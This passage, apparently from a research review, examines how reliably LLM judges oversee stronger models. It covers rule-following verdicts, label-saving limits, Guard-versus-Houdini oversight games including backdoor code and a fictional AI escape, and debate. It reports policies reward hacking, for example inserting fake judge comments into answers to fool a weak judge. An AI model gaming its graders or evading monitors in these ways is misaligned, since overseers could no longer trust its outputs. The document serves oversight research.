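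The same study gives some reason to doubt that separate verdicts are more accurate. On medical criteria, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 83.0% of the time when judging them separately and 81.5% when judging them together. Qwen3-8B agreed with it more often when judging them together (77.3%, against 72.9%). GPT-4.1 is only another judge, so a comparison with human labels could give a different result.

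### Which remedies worked

Forcing the judge to go through the rules one by one did not reliably reduce inconsistency. It reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges Liao and colleagues tested, but increased it for Muse Glimmer 30B and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Training worked better, cutting Gemma-4-31B's inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The researchers rewarded the model when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the verdicts it had originally given on single rules. Training changed 36% of its overall verdicts but fewer than 4% of its single-rule verdicts, so the judge had moved towards the stricter readings it uses when judging rules one at a time. If those readings are too strict, as they may be for a rule like "Be curious", training made the judge worse.

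Clearer rules also helped. The researchers had Gemma-4-31B search for cases that the rules left ambiguous and revise the rules to settle them. With the two best revisions, the same model became consistent as a judge on 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations where it had been inconsistent, and became inconsistent on 4.0% where it had been consistent. Both revisions added exemptions and stated which rules take precedence. A ranking alone may not be enough, because OpenAI's original ranking of its rules reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two. Even when the researchers counted missed violations only for the highest-ranked rules, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations.

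Developers can avoid the interference by checking each rule in a separate call, but this takes 57 calls per reply, and each call adds another chance of a false alarm. Separate calls are more practical for a few rules that allow no exceptions. With five such rules and the same 2% false-alarm rate, the checks would flag about 10% of compliant replies for a second look.

### Has the answering model outgrown the judge?

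In both main experiments, the conduct stayed the same and only the presentation of the rules changed, so a stronger answering model can't explain why the verdicts changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the problem with the melatonin reply when it had one rule to apply. These weaknesses don't depend on how strong the judged model is. A more capable judge may have fewer of them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on wording suggest, but Liao and colleagues did not test a judge that capable on long sets of rules.

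Stronger agents could still make rule-breaking harder to judge, for example by taking on longer tasks. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests whether judges notice reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task. The four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two sources of long tool-use records than on four other sources. The sources differ in more than length, so this is only weak evidence that longer records are harder to judge.

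To separate the two causes, researchers would need to keep the judge and rules the same, give the same tasks to models of different strengths, and have people label the records without knowing which model produced them. The judge would see each record once with only the most relevant rule and once with the full set. If it missed the same share of violations for every model, the weakness would be in the judge itself. If it missed a larger share for stronger models even when given only one rule, the judge would be falling behind as models got stronger. The comparison should match records by length and type of violation and leave out models trained on the judge's verdicts, since some models learn to produce answers their graders rate highly.

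Im's study uses part of this design, with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 as the agents. The main judge's agreement with the benchmark's own scoring ranged from 49% for the smaller agent on airline tasks to 68% for the larger one on retail tasks. But the judge passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures and almost all of the rest, so its agreement mostly reflects how often the agent succeeded and is weak evidence of whether one agent's violations were harder to spot.

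*EvilGenie* (2025) tested coding agents of differing capability and found LLM judges highly effective at detecting reward hacking. However, people reviewed only the solutions that a judge or an automated test had flagged, and the researchers assumed the rest were honest. If stronger agents' violations escaped every detector more often, those agents would appear better behaved. This is a reasonable worry because Li found that judges accept more failed patches from more capable agents, although a patch can fail without breaking any rules.

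Reviewing unflagged records as well would fix this, but the better a model behaves, the more records people must read to find the same number of violations. If a weaker model breaks a rule in 20% of its records and a stronger one in 2%, finding 100 violations means reading about 500 records from the weaker model and about 5,000 from the stronger one.

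## Forecasting where oversight will fail first

The table compares the domains. Judges' scores are balanced or pairwise accuracy unless marked otherwise, so guessing would score 50%. Each row comes from different tests, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| Domain | Mechanical check | Best recent judge score | Expert agreement | Do stronger judges help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
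| Formal proofs | Lean | None needed | Matters only for the statement | No need |
| Written proofs | Lean, once someone formalises them | 88% (olympiad), 77% (university) | About 90% (olympiad) | Yes |
| Patches that passed their tests | Stricter tests | 74% | Maintainers accept 68% of merged human patches | A little |
| Web tasks by agents | Fixed rules, which miss many successes | 83% (2025) | 89% | Unclear |
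| Health answers | None | F1 of 0.71 | F1 of 0.67 | No clear gain |
| Legal answers, compared whole | None | Rank correlation of 0.38 | Rank correlation of 0.91 | Untested |
| Professional work products | None | 66% | 71% | Untested |
| Stories | None | 82% | Not measured | Written reasoning does, size does not |
| Research proposals | None | 60% | 77% | No clear gain |
| Compliance with written rules | Only for recorded actions | 64% | 74% | Somewhat |

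Oversight may not fail first in the domains where judges score lowest today. Human labels or help from other AI models may make up for a weak judge, and a judge with a high score may lose accuracy quickly as the models it judges improve.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer can measure a new policy with a biased judge by having experts label some of the answers and correcting for the difference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels this saves. Suppose experts mark a random sample of answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge marks the sample and a very large number of other answers. The corrected estimate of the policy's accuracy is

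judge's average mark on the other answers + average of (expert mark − judge mark) on the sample.

The second term cancels the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average. Its precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. If the developer weights this estimate optimally against the experts' plain average, using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ². Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better unless it uses information about the individual questions.

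Their main theorem concerns judges whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's answers are. For such a judge ρ² is at most one half, so it saves at most half the labels. Four steps lead to this bound:

1. A judge that accepted everything would be right exactly as often as the policy. The real judge is right no more often than that, so at least half of the answers it rejects must be correct. Otherwise its rejections would have put it ahead.
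2. The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time overall, and its rejections at most half the time. Its acceptances must therefore be right at least half the time.
3. Wrong answers thus make up at most half of the rejected group and at most half of the accepted group. If w is the share of wrong answers in a group, the variance that remains there is w(1 − w), which is at least w/2.
4. Averaged over both groups, the remaining variance is at least (1 − p)/2, where p is the policy's accuracy. Before anyone saw the verdicts it was p(1 − p), which is less than 1 − p. The verdicts have therefore removed at most half of it.

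Many judges save far fewer labels. Suppose again that a policy is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers. The judge saves 23% of the labels if it detects 68% of errors, but only 0.5% if it detects 17%.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on the chat benchmark MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving exceeded half only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities increased the possible saving slightly. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it then just exceeded half for a slightly weaker model, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

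The limit loosens quickly when checking is easier than answering. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the policy could save up to 95% of the labels. But it gets harder for a judge to make fewer mistakes than the policy as policies improve. A judge that is right 80% of the time makes half as many mistakes as a policy that is right 60% of the time, but four times as many as a policy that is right 95% of the time.

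Skipping the correction can be worse than paying for labels. Suppose a judge grades two policies on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and both policies are right wherever the judge is right. The better policy is then right on more of the questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those correct answers as errors, so the better policy gets the lower score.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers in its estimate. This can help if those rates stay the same for the new policy, but they did not for Li's coding agents.

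The theorem is about the cost of measuring a policy's average score, and it assumes expert labels are correct. It does not imply that a weak judge is useless for choosing among answers, or that a developer who pays for enough labels will be misled.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. From the win rates between pairs of models, they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's,

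chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then related these task ratings to general skill, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Their curve has three parts. Models with too little general skill to play all get about the same low task rating. Above that threshold, the task rating rises in a straight line with general skill, then levels off once more skill brings no benefit. The curve for a simple counting game had all three parts. For the four oversight games, the researchers left out a flat part where the data did not justify it.

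| Game | What the Guard has to do | Houdini's rating as general skill rises | Guard's rating as general skill rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Rises steeply | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
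| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

If each point of general skill adds one point to the task rating and the two roles are equally hard, a 400-point gap in general skill produces a 400-point gap in task ratings. The Guard then wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. The estimates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to this partly by coincidence, because neither game fits those assumptions. In debate, the judge's estimated chance of winning is barely above 50%.

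The published estimates also cover *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Under the same assumptions, two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time separately and 6% of the time together, which is worse than one step of 400. If the Guard's role were easier by 400 points, one step of 400 would succeed 50% of the time, and two steps of 200 would both succeed 58% of the time. Nesting therefore helps only if the overseer has an advantage over a model of equal skill.

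These percentages are a poor guide to real judging. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so any figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The games also differ from ordinary judging in ways that affect the results:

- In debate, one of the two debaters always defends the right answer. More skilful debaters strengthen both sides, which probably explains why Houdini's rating stays flat. A policy that submits a wrong answer to a judge usually has no opponent.
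- In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger author did not make it harder to detect. This differs from the earlier results on mathematics and software, where judges missed more of the stronger models' errors.
- In Wargames, a language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped, so the result itself depends on a learned judge.

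The researchers also told Houdini to deceive, but most of the errors that judges miss in practice are probably honest mistakes. The method is more useful than the numbers, because a developer could rate judges and policies separately on real tasks, such as reviewing patches, and see which rating rises faster.

### Whether debate and critique help weak judges

A weak judge may do better if another strong model points out the flaws in an answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of questions. The paper compared debate to a judge answering alone and to *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge.

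Debate helped most on reading questions where only the debaters could see the article. Judges who saw a debate did better than judges who answered without the article, but not better than judges who had read it. On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but consultancy was an easy baseline to beat because the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

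On code and logic puzzles, newer models gained more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, with a critic that decided for itself whether to agree with a proposed answer. When the judge heard the critic as well as the proposer's defence, macro F1 was 7 to 16 points higher for three pairs and no different for the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed.

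The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition was met when gpt-oss-20B was the judge. Its critic was no more accurate than it was, and it largely stopped checking. The share of its correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability, because the three pairs that gained were also the most capable. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a single critique may be enough when the aim is only to label an answer.

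All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of them had judges that gained nothing. A generation-verification gap in the critic therefore does not guarantee that its judge will benefit.

The best recent evidence on human judges concerns scientific claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy brought no improvement.

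With about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% accuracy is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The study deliberately included many people who began with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some misconceptions but did not make these people reliable judges. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% with weighted voting.

AI judges had mixed results on the same claims. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain. Adding more AI judges brought no significant gain, as one would expect if the judges make many of the same mistakes.

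*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) selected debate prompts for their win rate and found that judges became more accurate as debaters won more often. This is the opposite of what we would expect if debaters trained to win learned to mislead the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested full reinforcement learning in mathematics, with a frozen judge weaker than the policy. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its answers. About 90% of its answers contained them 30% of the way through training, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The verdicts stayed about as accurate as before when a critic was included. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on mechanically checked answers.

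That success depended on a word limit for critiques. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. A 150-word limit prevented this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. None of these experiments covers legal work, professional work or research proposals, so nobody knows whether a critic would help with most of the lowest scores in the table.

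### Where nobody can check the outcome

One forecast is that oversight will fail first in work such as research planning and strategic advice, and last in formal mathematics. The table fits this forecast fairly well. Judges of research proposals did poorly on TASTE, and a company would have to run the experiments to learn which choices were wrong.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers frontier agents produced.

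This evidence is about policies, and it partly counts against the forecast. If policies improve slowly at open-ended work, their judges have more time to catch up. The reviewers also easily rejected the papers, so human oversight worked in that case. Oversight will be harder when agents write papers that experts find convincing. A judge that scores near chance may never have been good at the task, in which case its low score does not show a decline.

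To refute the forecast, researchers would have to follow proposals until their results were known. The forecast would be wrong if, over several generations of policies, judges remained as good as before at picking successful proposals while judges of checkable work became less accurate.

### Where policies advance fastest

If the speed of progress matters most, learned judges should fall behind first in mathematics and software. This forecast has the best evidence of actual decline. Zhou and colleagues' judges caught fewer errors from stronger policies, and Li's judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. Singh and colleagues also found that judges trained on weak models' answers lost accuracy on strong ones. Dorner and colleagues' theorem also supports the forecast, because its limit applies sooner where policies are usually right.

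Judges have also improved quickly in these fields, and developers replace older judges with newer ones. A fair test would therefore pair the best judge and the best policy from each generation. If the judges' error detection stayed level across several such pairs in mathematics and software, this forecast would be wrong.

Even if learned judges fall behind in mathematics and software, the harm may be limited. Policies advance quickly in these fields partly because mechanical checks supply reliable rewards, and developers can use the same checks in place of a judge. But the checks leave out some questions, such as whether a Lean statement means what its author intended or whether maintainers would accept a patch. If policies learn to satisfy the checks much faster than judges learn to answer those questions, oversight could fail early even in a field that looks well protected.

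### Where training puts the most pressure on the judge

When oversight fails may depend less on the domain than on how developers use the judge's verdicts. If so, a judge that supplies rewards can fail within a single training run, but would stay useful for longer if it only graded finished models. Health advice and instruction following would be at risk because developers already train policies on rubrics in both domains.

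Researchers observed this in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments and in the mathematics experiment without a critic, where the judge's rewards kept rising after the policy's accuracy had begun to fall. A developer with known answers could have stopped training when accuracy peaked, but the rising reward would have looked like progress to anyone without them.

However, pressure alone doesn't determine where oversight will fail. A better judge's verdicts did not get worse during the medical experiments, and debate kept a weak judge fairly steady in mathematics.

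A direct test would compare two policies of equal ability, only one of which had been trained on the judge's verdicts. If the judge missed the same share of errors from both, training pressure would not be the cause of the misses. If it missed a much larger share from the policy trained on its verdicts, the developer would have good reason to reserve a separate judge for evaluation only.

### Where human labels are unreliable

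Developers use expert labels to train judges, test them and correct their scores. If experts share a mistake, it can pass through all three stages without anyone noticing. A judge could then match its labels more closely every year without getting better at the task. This risk is likely greatest for health answers, professional work and compliance with rules, because experts often disagree there.

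The evidence only partly supports the idea that judges fail where human labels are unreliable. Noise in the experts' judgments accounted for about half of the GDPval grader's shortfall, and people often disagreed about whether customer-service agents had followed the rules. But law is a strong counterexample, because GPT-5.4 ranked whole answers poorly even though attorneys ranked them very consistently.

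Disagreement may also come from vague instructions, which are easier to fix than a lack of expertise. Experts judging websites agreed far more often when they used a list of specific checks. But such a list can leave out things that matter, so higher agreement does not always mean better judgment.

The forecast would be wrong if better labels made no difference. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a judge on quick verdicts from single experts and another on careful verdicts from several experts, then compare both copies' judgments with outcomes that became known later. If both copies missed the same errors, unreliable labels would not be the main problem.

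### Cases that separate the forecasts

A failure in judging AI safety research could have several causes, so it would not settle which forecast is right. Outcomes are hard to check, experts disagree, and a company might also train on the judge's verdicts. Legal work is more informative because attorneys can agree closely on answers that no machine can check. If AI judges failed early on legal work, that would favour the first forecast over the fourth.

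Comparing judges of code quality with judges of legal answers could help show whether judges fall behind because models progress fast or because there is no mechanical check. Coding agents improve quickly, but tests leave out much of what maintainers want. Researchers could keep both kinds of judge out of training and have several experts label the work of each new model generation. If the code judges fell behind much sooner, fast progress would be the likelier cause. If both fell behind at the same rate, the lack of a mechanical check would explain more.
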